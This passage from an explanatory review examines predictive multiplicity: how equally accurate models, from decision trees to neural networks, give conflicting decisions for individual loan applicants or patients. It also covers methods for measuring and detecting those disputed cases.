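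Sampled disagreement also depends on how thoroughly one searches for conflicting models. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* compares two searches for linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best accuracy. One trains classifiers to disagree with the best one as much as possible overall. For each training case, the other looks for an accurate classifier that changes the decision. On the COMPAS rearrest data, the first search found disputed decisions for 12% of people and the second for 50%. On data about police stops in New York, the figures were 12% and 53%. Both searches used the same model family and accuracy tolerance, so expressiveness cannot explain the difference.

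Networks produced by ordinary training are a poor guide to the full set of equal-score networks, because training isn't designed to find disagreement and may favour an unusual part of the set. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, with networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data. Among the wider networks, those trained by gradient descent were 11.5 to 28.6 percentage points more accurate on new data than the random ones. In one comparison, the accuracies were 84.1% and 68.7%.

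### Wider neural networks

The width of an image-recognition network is the number of filters in each layer. Wider networks can represent more classifiers, so width is a convenient way to vary expressiveness. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues tested how width affects agreement between training runs. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The widths ranged from 1 to the usual 64, and each network was trained for 4,000 passes through the data.

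To compare two runs, they picked three training images at random and used both networks to classify 2,500 points on the plane of images formed by mixing the three. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which the networks agree. It covers inputs between the available images, where disagreement could otherwise go unnoticed, but many of these mixtures don't look like real photographs.

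Agreement was high for very narrow and very wide networks and lower for those in between. The drop was sharpest when Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. At a width of about 10, the networks could only just fit nearly all the training data, including most of the wrong labels. This point is called the interpolation threshold. Networks of this width divided the plane into many small fragments, which differed from run to run. At a width of 20 there were fewer fragments, and at 64 the boundaries were smooth again.

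As the networks grew beyond the threshold, the patches of wrong answers they formed around mislabelled images got bigger, but the error on new images fell. Somepalli and colleagues therefore concluded that most of the extra errors came from unnecessary twists in the boundary rather than from these patches. With correct labels, agreement still dipped slightly, but not enough to produce a visible peak in the error.

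The narrowest networks agreed well with each other but made many mistakes, since they couldn't fit the data closely. Agreement depended on the training method as well as width. A ResNet-18 network can represent the same set of classifiers however it is trained, but its reproducibility score was 79.8% with Adam, 83.7% with stochastic gradient descent, and 87.2% when the researchers added a technique that looks for solutions whose error changes little when the weights change.

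*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 16 widths, three random starting points and up to 20% label noise. It measured disagreement between a network's own answers and those of a separate decoder that read the network's internal representation, and again found a peak near the interpolation threshold. The result supports the idea that networks near the threshold use their information erratically, but it doesn't directly repeat the comparison between training runs.

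### Larger networks for medical images

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of the EfficientNet image classifier, B0 with 5.3 million adjustable parameters and B4 with 19.5 million, on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 copies of each on every data set, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. A patient counts as disputed here if the 50 copies of the same size do not all give the same diagnosis.

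| Images | Accuracy, B0 | Accuracy, B4 | Change in share of patients disputed | Patients who entered or left dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | +0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | +0.6 points | 5.4% |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 86.7% | 91.1% | −9.9 points | 14.3% |
| X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | −0.1 points | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | −12.8 points | 30.8% |

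Disagreement fell substantially on the two data sets where the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and hardly changed on the others. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that greater capacity reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy. One reason is that when two networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Earlier research also found that independently trained networks disagree about as often as they make errors, provided their combined predictions give realistic probabilities.

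The abdominal CT result is a small exception, since accuracy and disagreement both rose slightly. The ultrasound result may exaggerate the effect of capacity on equally accurate models. The accuracy of the B0 copies had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with 1.4 for B4, so some of the original disagreement may have been between better and worse models. A statistical test did not detect a difference in their accuracy, but the ultrasound data set is small.

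The share of disputed patients can stay stable while individual patients move into or out of dispute. On the X-rays, the share fell by 0.1 percentage points, but 5.2% of patients moved, in nearly equal numbers each way. On the ultrasound images, about 22% of patients left dispute and 9% entered it. All the small networks agreed on the diagnosis for those 9%, but the large networks don't, so the diagnosis now depends on which large network the hospital uses.

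The experiment compares a large network with a larger one, both with more parameters than there were training images. Lockfisch and colleagues note that earlier evidence for the opposite trend came from comparing linear models with deep networks. Results from one part of the range of expressiveness need not apply to the other, as the rise and fall with ResNet-18 shows.

### Why better models can agree more

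Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain mathematically how agreement can improve with size. They consider models that predict a number, such as the probability of repayment, and measure error by the average squared difference from the truth. If *f* and *g* are two models and *m* is their average, then

average squared gap between *f* and *g* = 2 × ( error of *f* + error of *g* − 2 × error of *m* )

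For example, suppose a borrower repaid, so the right answer is 1, and the two models predicted 0.5 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, and the squared error of their averaged prediction, 0.7, is 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.26 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 gap between the predictions. If two models disagree a lot, their mean squared error must therefore be a lot higher than that of their averaged prediction.

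The average of two networks with *n* internal nodes is itself a network with 2*n* nodes, so it cannot beat the best network of that size. If *f* and *g* both have the lowest error possible with *n* nodes, this gives

average squared gap ≤ 4 × ( lowest error with *n* nodes − lowest error with 2*n* nodes )

If doubling the network would reduce the error from 0.100 to 0.098, the average squared gap between the two models' predictions is at most 0.008, or a typical gap of about 0.09. The same formula works for trees that predict numbers if the depth doubles instead. The gap is small when both models are close to the best of their size and doubling that size would help little, even if neither model is accurate.

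Eaton and colleagues point out that the gain from doubling a network's size usually shrinks as a power of that size. For large networks, the exponent is typically between 0.05 and 0.5. Halving the limit on disagreement requires a network four times as large if the exponent is 0.5, and about a million times as large if it is 0.05.

These limits apply to predicted numbers, and a small gap between numbers can still reverse a decision. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to the same class. The squared gap is only 0.0004, but the models give opposite answers if the cutoff is 0.5. The limits also apply only to pairs of models. As in the earlier example with 10,000 types of people, each pair in a large set can agree on almost everyone, while most people still get conflicting predictions from at least one pair.

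The same mathematics casts some doubt on an explanation in *Cross-model Fairness*, where Sokol and colleagues suspected that disagreement was high on the Adult census data because AdaBoost, which combines many decision trees, was too volatile and expressive. They said they could not confirm this without further analysis. They used different methods on their other two data sets, which had at most 100 validation cases, compared with 4,885 for Adult, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expressiveness. Eaton and colleagues prove that for gradient boosting, a related method, the limit on the squared gap falls in proportion to the number of trees added, even though each tree makes the model more expressive. Their proof covers numerical predictions, not AdaBoost's yes-or-no answers. A direct test would vary the depth or number of trees on the Adult data and keep everything else the same.

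### Noise and simpler models

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argue that noise in the outcomes produces many good models and favours simple ones. Outcomes are noisy when, for example, two borrowers have identical records but only one loses her job. Rudin (2025) summarises the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. Developers respond by choosing a simpler family of models, and a larger fraction of that family performs about equally well.

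The second step is to explain why simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. Suppose the set of good models is large enough to include everything within some distance of a complicated polynomial. Some of those models are smoother, and if the distance is large enough, at least one is a polynomial of lower degree. Rudin concludes that a problem with a great many good models will generally have a simple one that is just as accurate. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear method.

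The argument assumes that simple functions can approximate the complex ones well. Rudin also limits it to noisy problems and contrasts them with image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. This difference in noise may be one reason complex networks do well on photographs but offer little advantage on many tables of personal data.

### Many good models with few conflicts

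The "larger fraction" in Rudin's argument is called the Rashomon ratio, which Hsu and Calmon define as the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the whole family. The lender's perfect thresholds lie between 42 and 50 thousand, so the ratio is 8% if the family contains every threshold from 0 to 100 thousand, and 40% if it contains only those from 40 to 60 thousand. The disputable region is the same in both cases, so a simpler family can have a higher Rashomon ratio without any more disagreement.

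The number of good models is no better as a measure. If thresholds can be any whole number of pounds, 8,000 of them are perfect, but they never conflict if no applicant earns between 42 and 50 thousand. A related measure, the pattern Rashomon ratio, counts different sets of predictions instead of different models. Thresholds can label the ten people in the validation set in 11 ways, and all the perfect thresholds label them the same way, so this ratio is 1 in 11. Hsu and Calmon warn that the ratio takes a lot of computation for large data sets.

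*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for trained networks. With a tolerance of up to three percentage points, the aspects of training that determined how many models qualified were different from those that determined how much the models disagreed. A developer therefore cannot use the number of qualifying models to predict how many people will receive conflicting answers.

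Noise can also leave the location of the disagreement unchanged. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* created an artificial data set with 9,000 people in two dense clusters and 1,000 in four sparse ones, then flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. Near-best linear classifiers continued to disagree mainly about the sparse clusters. In the dense clusters, correct labels still far outnumbered wrong ones, so a classifier that mislabeled most of those people would have been too inaccurate to count as near-best.

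## Experiments on greedy and random training

A lender can use only one member of the equal-score set, and its training procedure determines which one. Some procedures return practically the same model every time. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy of the runs had a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points. This kind of training has a single best solution, and every run reaches it. Getting the same model every time doesn't make the disputable region any smaller. A lender that always chose the highest perfect threshold would also get the same model every time, but it would decline an applicant earning 46 thousand whom other perfect thresholds approve.

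Even a deterministic training procedure depends on how the data happened to turn out. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) describe collecting data and training on it as drawing one model at random from the good ones. If a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying defaults, the lender trains on the label "decline", though the opposite label was four times as likely. George and colleagues ask whether a fixed way of choosing a model resolves the disagreement among the good models or hides it.

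### How one label can change a tree

Decision trees are sensitive to such accidents. Most programs build them greedily, choosing the best question at each step and never revising it. Suppose a lender has eight past borrowers and wants a tree with at most two questions per applicant.

| Borrowers | Steady job | Savings | Free of debt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
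| 1 | yes | yes | no | decline |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 2 | no | no | yes | decline |
| 1 | no | no | no | decline |

The program tries each question first and counts the mistakes that remain if each branch gives its majority answer. Asking about the job leaves one mistake, the borrower who has a job and savings but also debts. Asking about either savings or debt leaves two, so the program starts with the job question. Everyone without a job has the label "decline", so that branch needs no more questions. Among the five people with jobs, the debt question separates the four approvals from the one refusal. The finished tree approves people who have a job and no debts, and it classifies all eight borrowers correctly.

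Suppose the one borrower with a job but no savings had fallen ill and defaulted, so that her label was "decline". Asking about the job first would leave two mistakes, asking about savings one, and asking about debt three. The new tree therefore asks about savings first and then, as before, about debt. It approves people who have savings and no debts, and it also fits all eight of its training labels.

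If the validation set contains only the other four kinds of borrower in the table, everyone in it has both a job and savings or neither, and both trees score 100%. But the first tree approves a new applicant with a job, no savings and no debts, while the second rejects them. The decisions are reversed for an applicant with savings, no job and no debts, a combination that doesn't appear in the training data.

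Real programs usually score a question by how mixed the labels in each branch are, using Gini impurity or entropy, instead of by counting mistakes. Both measures lead to the same two trees here, but *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) tested them on 127 data sets and found that Gini performed as well as entropy and was clearly more stable. Entropy uses a logarithm, which turns tiny changes in the estimated probability of a rare outcome into large changes in a question's score. Deeper trees were also less stable, because their smaller groups are more sensitive to sampling noise. These results measure variation in overall performance between runs, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

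### Leaf regret and structural regret

A changed label can alter someone's prediction even if the tree's questions stay the same. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf, where the predicted chance of repayment is the share of training borrowers in that leaf who repaid. Changing one of their labels from repaid to defaulted lowers that share. A changed label can also change the questions, as in the example, and send the person to a leaf with different training borrowers. Cavus (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*.

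The measure builds on what George and colleagues call regret. Imagine keeping the same borrowers but drawing their labels again, each according to that borrower's true chance of repaying, and training a new model each time. A person's regret is the variance of her predicted probability across those models. For a fixed leaf with *n* borrowers, each with a true chance *p* of repaying, it has a simple formula:

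leaf regret = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

With 25 borrowers and a repayment chance of 80%, leaf regret is 0.0064. Its square root is 0.08, so the prediction typically moves by about eight percentage points from one draw to another. With 100 borrowers, it moves by about four. Leaf regret is at most 1/(4*n*), so a lender can limit it by requiring larger leaves. However, Cavus found that the predictions then fitted the data less well.

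Structural regret is the variance that comes from changes in the tree itself. For any person,

total variance = average leaf regret + structural regret

Cavus tested this on three financial data sets. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real borrowers, so Cavus estimated them with logistic regression, used the estimates to draw 200 new sets of labels, and trained a tree on each.

| Data set | Leaf regret | Structural regret | Ratio |
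|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 |

Structural regret was larger on all three datasets, and more than 15 times larger on the credit-card data. These are variances, so the typical shifts in prediction differ by less. On the credit-card data, changes within leaves moved a prediction by about one percentage point, and changes in structure moved it by about four. On the home-equity data, the shifts were about four and ten points, respectively.

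Cavus's procedure for estimating structural regret probably overstates it slightly. It retrains the tree on random resamples of the data and uses the whole variance of the predictions as the estimate, which includes some noise from within the leaves. Subtracting the leaf regret once would lower the credit-card ratio from about 15 to about 14, so the main finding would still hold.

Other limits matter more for disputable regions. The redrawn labels follow a logistic regression, and real repayment may be more or less predictable than those labels. The measure also ignores whether the trees are equally accurate. George and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a procedure that justified using one model would have justified using the others. A change of four points reverses a decision only for someone near the cutoff, so regret alone doesn't determine whether a person is in a disputable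 region. The experiment covers only single trees with two possible outcomes. It also doesn't compare greedy trees with trees built in another way, so it can't show how much of the structural regret is due to greediness.

### Listing every good tree

To find out what greedy training misses, researchers need the complete set of good trees. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four, too many to check one at a time. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* with TreeFARMS, a program that can discard huge numbers of trees without building them.

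TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. It finds the lowest possible score, sets a cutoff slightly above it, and then works through partly built trees. It scores each one as if the unfinished branches will make only unavoidable mistakes, which occur when people with identical records have different labels. If that score exceeds the cutoff, every way of completing the tree will exceed it too, so the program discards them all at once.

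Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with several other ways of training many trees, including greedy training on random subsets of the data. On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, one of the other methods produced 488 distinct trees and the rest produced about 20,000 each, but many of these were not good enough to qualify. They conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set of good trees.

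*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes SORTD, a faster program that lists good trees from best to worst. For each possible first question, it combines the best left subtree with the best right subtree, then replaces one of them with the next best, and so on. A user can stop after the best thousand trees, and producing the full list is up to 100 times faster than with TreeFARMS. Arslan and colleagues also repeated the comparison for trees that predict numbers. In one minute, repeated training found orders of magnitude fewer good trees than SORTD, whether each run was greedy or found the best tree for its sample.

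Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, save more time by no longer guaranteeing that they find the whole set. Their program, PRAXIS, quickly completes a tree after each possible question and drops the question if the resulting tree is too poor. PRAXIS usually recovers almost all of the set. Retraining their quick method on random resamples did much worse, which suggests that repeated training is the problem, whatever the method.

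All these programs need yes-or-no features, so each number must first be turned into a few questions. If the only income question is "at least 45 thousand?", all the perfect thresholds between 42 and 50 thousand reduce to one, and the disagreement between them disappears. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduces a method that works with the original numbers, and confirms that coarse questions can hide conflicting predictions. The programs also select trees by their score on the training data, with a penalty for size, so their lists don't quite match the sets of trees that score equally on a validation set.

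### Does greedy training enlarge the region?

In the example with eight borrowers, if the family contains every tree with at most two levels of questions, the equal-score set contains every such tree that scores 100%, however the lender trains its own. Greediness can affect which of these trees the lender is likely to find, but it can't add trees to the set, so it doesn't create the disputable regions.

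In the example, greedy training misses some important classifiers. One is a tree that checks savings first. It approves people with savings if they have no debts, and people without savings if they have a job. This tree classifies all eight original borrowers and every validation case correctly, but it approves an applicant with a job, debts and no savings, whom both greedy trees decline. Greedy training never finds it because checking savings first makes one more mistake than the best first question. The two greedy trees disagree about two of the eight possible kinds of applicant. Classifiers in the full set disagree about four, the same four that are missing from the validation set.

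*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) shows a similar pattern in real data sets. It takes complete sets of near-best trees and measures how often their questions match what a greedy program would have chosen at the same point. The share of matches generally rises towards the leaves, so good trees differ from greedy ones mostly near the top, where a different question affects the most people.

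It is less clear how much disagreement this hides, because a small sample of trees can reveal most of the conflicts. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that the exhaustive list raised ambiguity for COMPAS by only four percentage points. TreeFARMS can find thousands of times as many trees as ordinary training without finding many more disputed people, because the extra trees often disagree about the same people.

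Listing every good model in a family makes the disagreement figure exact for that family. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) enumerates every good rule list of up to three rules for COMPAS. A rule list is a chain of "if this, then that" statements, in which the first one that applies decides the case. For 29% of people, at least one list within one percentage point of the best accuracy gave a different prediction from the best list. A single such list could differ from the best one for 11% of people. Two lists further apart in accuracy, at 62.5% and 60.9%, gave different predictions for 32.5% of people.

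Exhaustive search can also reduce disagreement if it finds trees more accurate than any greedy one, because the lender can then raise the required score.

The few direct comparisons suggest that greedy training makes reruns vary only slightly more. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) compared two greedy programs with one that optimises the whole tree. Survival trees predict the time until an event such as death. Changes in the training data affected all three programs similarly, and the optimised trees were generally slightly more stable because they tended to be closer to the true tree. With 100 training cases, 26.5% of the optimised trees had fewer than two splits, compared with 29.5% and 33.1% for the greedy programs. All three became more stable with more data. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) likewise describes optimal trees as more stable than those built by rules of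 thumb, but still unstable.

Methods that combine many trees also provide some indirect evidence, since they work best when the trees make different mistakes. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) reports that combinations of optimal trees do better at first but often end up less accurate than combinations of greedy ones. It conjectures that optimal trees are too alike.

Greedy training can also give consistent but wrong results. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) tested both approaches on artificial data labeled by trees of depth three. Beyond a certain amount of data, the depth-limited greedy program kept choosing the same questions, so more data stopped helping and its accuracy stayed below that of the optimal trees. A lender that retrained such a program would see hardly any disagreement between runs, even though there would be better trees that treat some applicants differently.

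### Random choices in neural networks

Neural networks vary between runs even when the data stay the same. Training usually starts from random weights, takes the cases in random order, and may use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step to prevent overfitting. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of these three sources of randomness, varying that source and fixing the other two, and another 100 with all three varying. They repeated this for five data sets and four batch sizes (the number of cases the network processes before each adjustment).

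They kept only the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best network's, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and measured ambiguity on the test set. The accuracies below are for a batch size of 32 with all three sources varying.

| Data set | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 86.4% | highest when starting weights vary |
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | highest when starting weights vary |
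| Waveform (artificial signals) | 84.3% | less consistent difference between case order and dropout |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.7% | up to about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.1% | mostly below 20%, similar for all sources |

On the first three data sets, varying the starting weights often produced the fewest good networks but the most disagreement. It spread the networks' accuracies more widely, so fewer came within the tolerance of the best. On the handwritten digits, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points when the starting weights varied and 0.3 when the order or dropout did. The smaller sets of networks disagreed more even though ambiguity tends to rise with the number of models. When all three sources varied, the results were close to those for starting weights alone.

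Ambiguity levelled off on CIFAR-10 at moderate tolerances, which means a fairly small group of good networks already accounted for most of the conflicts. On several data sets, the conflicts were concentrated in a small share of cases, but they were more widespread on the two image data sets.

The results for each source depend on the values at which Apicella and colleagues fixed the others. For example, all the networks in the case-order condition started from the same weights, and different weights might have made the order matter more or less. The researchers also used small two-layer networks for the first three data sets and a deeper one for the images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the network from that of the data.

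Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that all sources of randomness have similar effects. Even changing a single bit in the starting weights led to very different networks. They attribute this to the instability of training, which amplifies any difference, whatever its source. Jordan confirmed the effect of changing a single bit, but found that it depended on the length of training.

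The two findings may be compatible. Jordan cites earlier work in which the order of the cases mattered less than the starting weights when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was too low. Apicella and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for the small networks and 0.1 for the image network. With small adjustments, a network may stay close to its starting weights. Larger adjustments may amplify every difference until it no longer matters whether it came from the starting weights or the order of the cases. Nobody has tested this explanation on their data sets.

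A developer who fixes every random choice will get the same network each time, but the choice of that network is still arbitrary, and predictions still vary with the training sample. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examined this variation between samples. Averaging networks trained from different random starts did not consistently reduce it, but bagging, which trains each model on a different resample of the data and combines their predictions, did.

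Retraining many networks to find disagreement is slow. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes a search that applies dropout to a trained network, with settings chosen to keep the altered copies nearly as accurate as the original. This search was 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining but, like them, it finds only some of the accurate networks.

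### Is the variation between runs harmless?

Jordan argues that differences in test accuracy between runs come mostly from chance in which images the test set contains. In the main experiment, Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. For new images of the same kind, Jordan estimated that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) found the same pattern in 10,000 runs of a much faster method.

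A short calculation shows why independently trained networks disagree about as often as they make errors. Suppose a share *q* of training runs would approve a certain kind of applicant, and the same share of those applicants would repay. Jordan calls this property class-wise calibration, and earlier research found that it roughly holds for trained networks. If it holds, a random run wrongly approves such an applicant with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and wrongly declines her with the same probability, so its error rate on these applicants is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Two random runs also disagree about her with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

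For two classes, Jordan also shows that when all runs are equally good in reality, the variance this produces in test accuracy is the error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. A lender with one model at 90.5% and another at 89.8% therefore has little reason to believe the first is better.

Jordan's result is useful to a lender deciding whether to train a hundred networks and keep the one with the top score, since the winner will probably be no better on new applicants. It doesn't answer the concern of an applicant the network declines. One of Jordan's test images got the correct label in 36.2% of the 60,000 runs and another in 60.7%, and whether a run was right about one had almost no bearing on whether it was right about the other. The errors balance out over thousands of images, but each image gets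 only one answer from the network in use. If anything, the result strengthens the applicant's case. There is almost no real difference in quality between these networks, so the lender has little basis for arguing that the one it chose is better than others that tied with it on the validation set.

Jordan also found exceptions in which the choice of run affects overall accuracy. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.52 points. Jordan also adapted the language model BERT-Large to a small data set 1,000 times, and the standard deviation was about 2.1 points, compared with only 0.2 for the smaller BERT-Base.

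Another exception is when the new cases differ from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ on sketches by more than a percentage point on average. A lender that starts serving people unlike its past borrowers could face the same problem, and it would not be able to tell from its old validation set which run was better for them.

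## Finding disagreement where there are no validation data

A lender that starts serving new kinds of people may wait years to learn which of them repay, so it can't tell which of its models is right about them. It can check much sooner whether the models agree, because that requires only the applications. It can run the same check on everyone it turned down, who could never have been in its validation set because they had no loan to repay.

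### Comparing models on unlabelled cases

The simplest method is to run the equally accurate models on a fairness validation set and look for people they classify differently. If any two models disagree about a person, that person is in the disputable region, whichever model is right. Sokol and colleagues note in *Cross-model Fairness* that the lender can use models left over from development.

If there are no conflicts, the lender still learns something about the region's size. Suppose the models disagree about a share *p* of the population. One random case misses that share with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *m* independent cases all miss it is

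(1 − *p*)^*m*

If the models disagree about 0.1% of people, the probability that a sample of 1,000 cases includes none of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The lender would need about 3,000 cases to reduce that to 5%. In general, if the models agree on all *m* cases, the lender can be 95% confident that they disagree about less than roughly 3/*m* of the population. That is 0.3% for 1,000 cases and 0.003% for 100,000. Even at 0.003%, the models could disagree about up to 30 people among a million customers.

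The calculation assumes that the cases are random draws from the people the lender will serve and that the lender fixed its models before looking at the cases. It also covers only the models the lender ran. Suppose those models are thresholds of 44, 45 and 47 thousand, which all approve an applicant earning 48 thousand. A threshold of 49 thousand is also perfect and would decline her, but the lender would not discover this by checking a million more applications. The lender can use more cases to estimate sampled disagreement better, but it needs more models to get closer to full disagreement.

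The lender can fill gaps in its fairness validation set with invented applicants, for example one at every income from 0 to 100 thousand. These applicants can reveal a disputable region that contains few real people, though the share of invented applicants in dispute is a poor estimate of the share of real applicants in dispute. The method also becomes impractical with many features, because ten values for each of twenty features make 10^20 possible applicants.

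### Searching for a rival model

The lender can also check a single applicant by finding the best score that any model in the family can reach while giving her the opposite decision. Suppose the lender's threshold is 49 and it has declined someone earning 46. A threshold of 45 would approve her and still score 100% on the ten validation cases, so she is in the disputable region. For someone earning 40, every threshold that approves her also approves the person at 42 who defaulted, so the best possible score is 90%. She is outside the region if models must score 100%, but inside it if they may score up to ten percentage points lower.

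This is easy with a single threshold. For linear classifiers with many features, Marx and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The classifier's weights can take any value, but each labelled case has a variable that is 1 if the classifier gets that case wrong and 0 if it doesn't. One constraint forces the chosen person's answer to change, and the solver searches for the weights that give the fewest mistakes.

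The solver tracks the number of mistakes made by the best rival it has found and a proven lower limit on the number any rival must make. Suppose the lender's classifier makes 100 mistakes and the lender tolerates up to 110. If the solver finds a rival with 108 mistakes, the person is in the disputable region. If the lower limit reaches 111, no acceptable rival exists and the person is outside it. If time runs out when the best rival makes 115 mistakes and the lower limit is 104, the case is unresolved. Counting unresolved cases as agreed gives a lower bound on ambiguity, and counting them as disputed gives an upper bound.

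One completed search per person is enough for every tolerance, because it finds the smallest loss of accuracy at which that person's answer can change. To save time, Marx and colleagues started each search from the best earlier classifier that gave the person the opposite answer. They used only training data, but the same program would work with validation labels and a new applicant, as the disputable region requires.

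An exact search can prove that no rival exists, which training many models cannot do. On the COMPAS data, 1,100 linear models trained with different penalties made conflicting predictions for 10% of people, while the exact search found rivals for 44%, so the 1,100 models missed more than three quarters of the people in dispute. For small decision trees, an exhaustive list can provide the same proof. There is no practical equivalent for large neural networks, so a search that finds no rival may simply have been too weak.

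A successful search always proves that the person is in the region. But if the model family can produce any labeling, the search succeeds for everyone outside the validation set, so success means little. The result is more informative if the lender searches only models it would consider using.

### Mapping the edges of the region

Finding a rival for one applicant doesn't show how far the disagreement extends around her. In *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) describe DIG, a program that estimates this extent for a given pool of models. DIG links each training case to nearby ones that the models unanimously place in the opposite class. It also links neighbours if the models disagree about one of them. It then creates an artificial case halfway along each link, runs all the models on it, and repeats the process on the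 two halves.

Suppose the lender has two models, with thresholds of 43 and 49, and DIG starts from training cases at 42 and 50. The models disagree at the midpoint, 46, and in the next round at 44 and 48. In the third round they disagree at 43 and agree at 49. DIG now places the disagreement between 42 and 49, and the true range is from 43 up to but not including 49. In an example from Renard and colleagues, a bank's model declines a loan for a 38-year-old, and the program reports that comparable models disagree between the ages of 38 and 40.

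They tested DIG on five data sets, using numeric features only, and pools of models whose scores were within five percentage points of each other. The detection score in the table is F1, which reaches 1 only if the program flags every disputed test case and no others. Precision is the share of a reported interval that is actually in dispute.

| Data set | Detection score | Precision before splitting links | Precision after |
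|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Boston housing | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Customer churn | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Online news | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The intervals were fairly accurate, but detection was much less reliable. It was still better than detection from an equal number of artificial cases drawn to resemble the training data, except on customer churn, where the best method using artificial cases scored 0.50. A lender that still has all its models can run them on the applicant directly, so poor detection is not a serious problem for it. The map is more useful for showing which features matter and where to collect more labels. On the Boston data, it showed a cluster of disagreement in places with high crime rates, where there were few training cases.

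DIG can miss whole areas of disagreement, because it doesn't search between two training cases that both get a unanimous "decline". In the earlier example of interval classifiers, if every known case is labeled "decline", two perfect classifiers can each approve a different narrow range of incomes between the known cases. DIG would find neither range, although the disputable region covers nearly everyone.

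### Scoring a single prediction

A lender may want a quick warning for each new applicant instead of a map. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, published in September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate propose a score for this. It combines the average prediction of several good models with a test of how much their predictions change when the input changes slightly:

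consistency = (distance of the average prediction from ½) − (average change in a model's prediction)

If the models give an applicant an average repayment chance of 0.80, and small changes to her data move their predictions by 0.05 on average, her score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the same changes move the predictions by 0.25, her score is 0.05.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that when an input scores highly for the whole set of good models, a random sample of those models will probably give it nearly as high a score. The chance of a much lower score falls exponentially as the number of models and small changes grows. The proof assumes that predictions don't change abruptly near the input and that every model's prediction is within a fixed distance of the average. The theorem does not cover inputs that fail these conditions or that don't score highly for the whole set.

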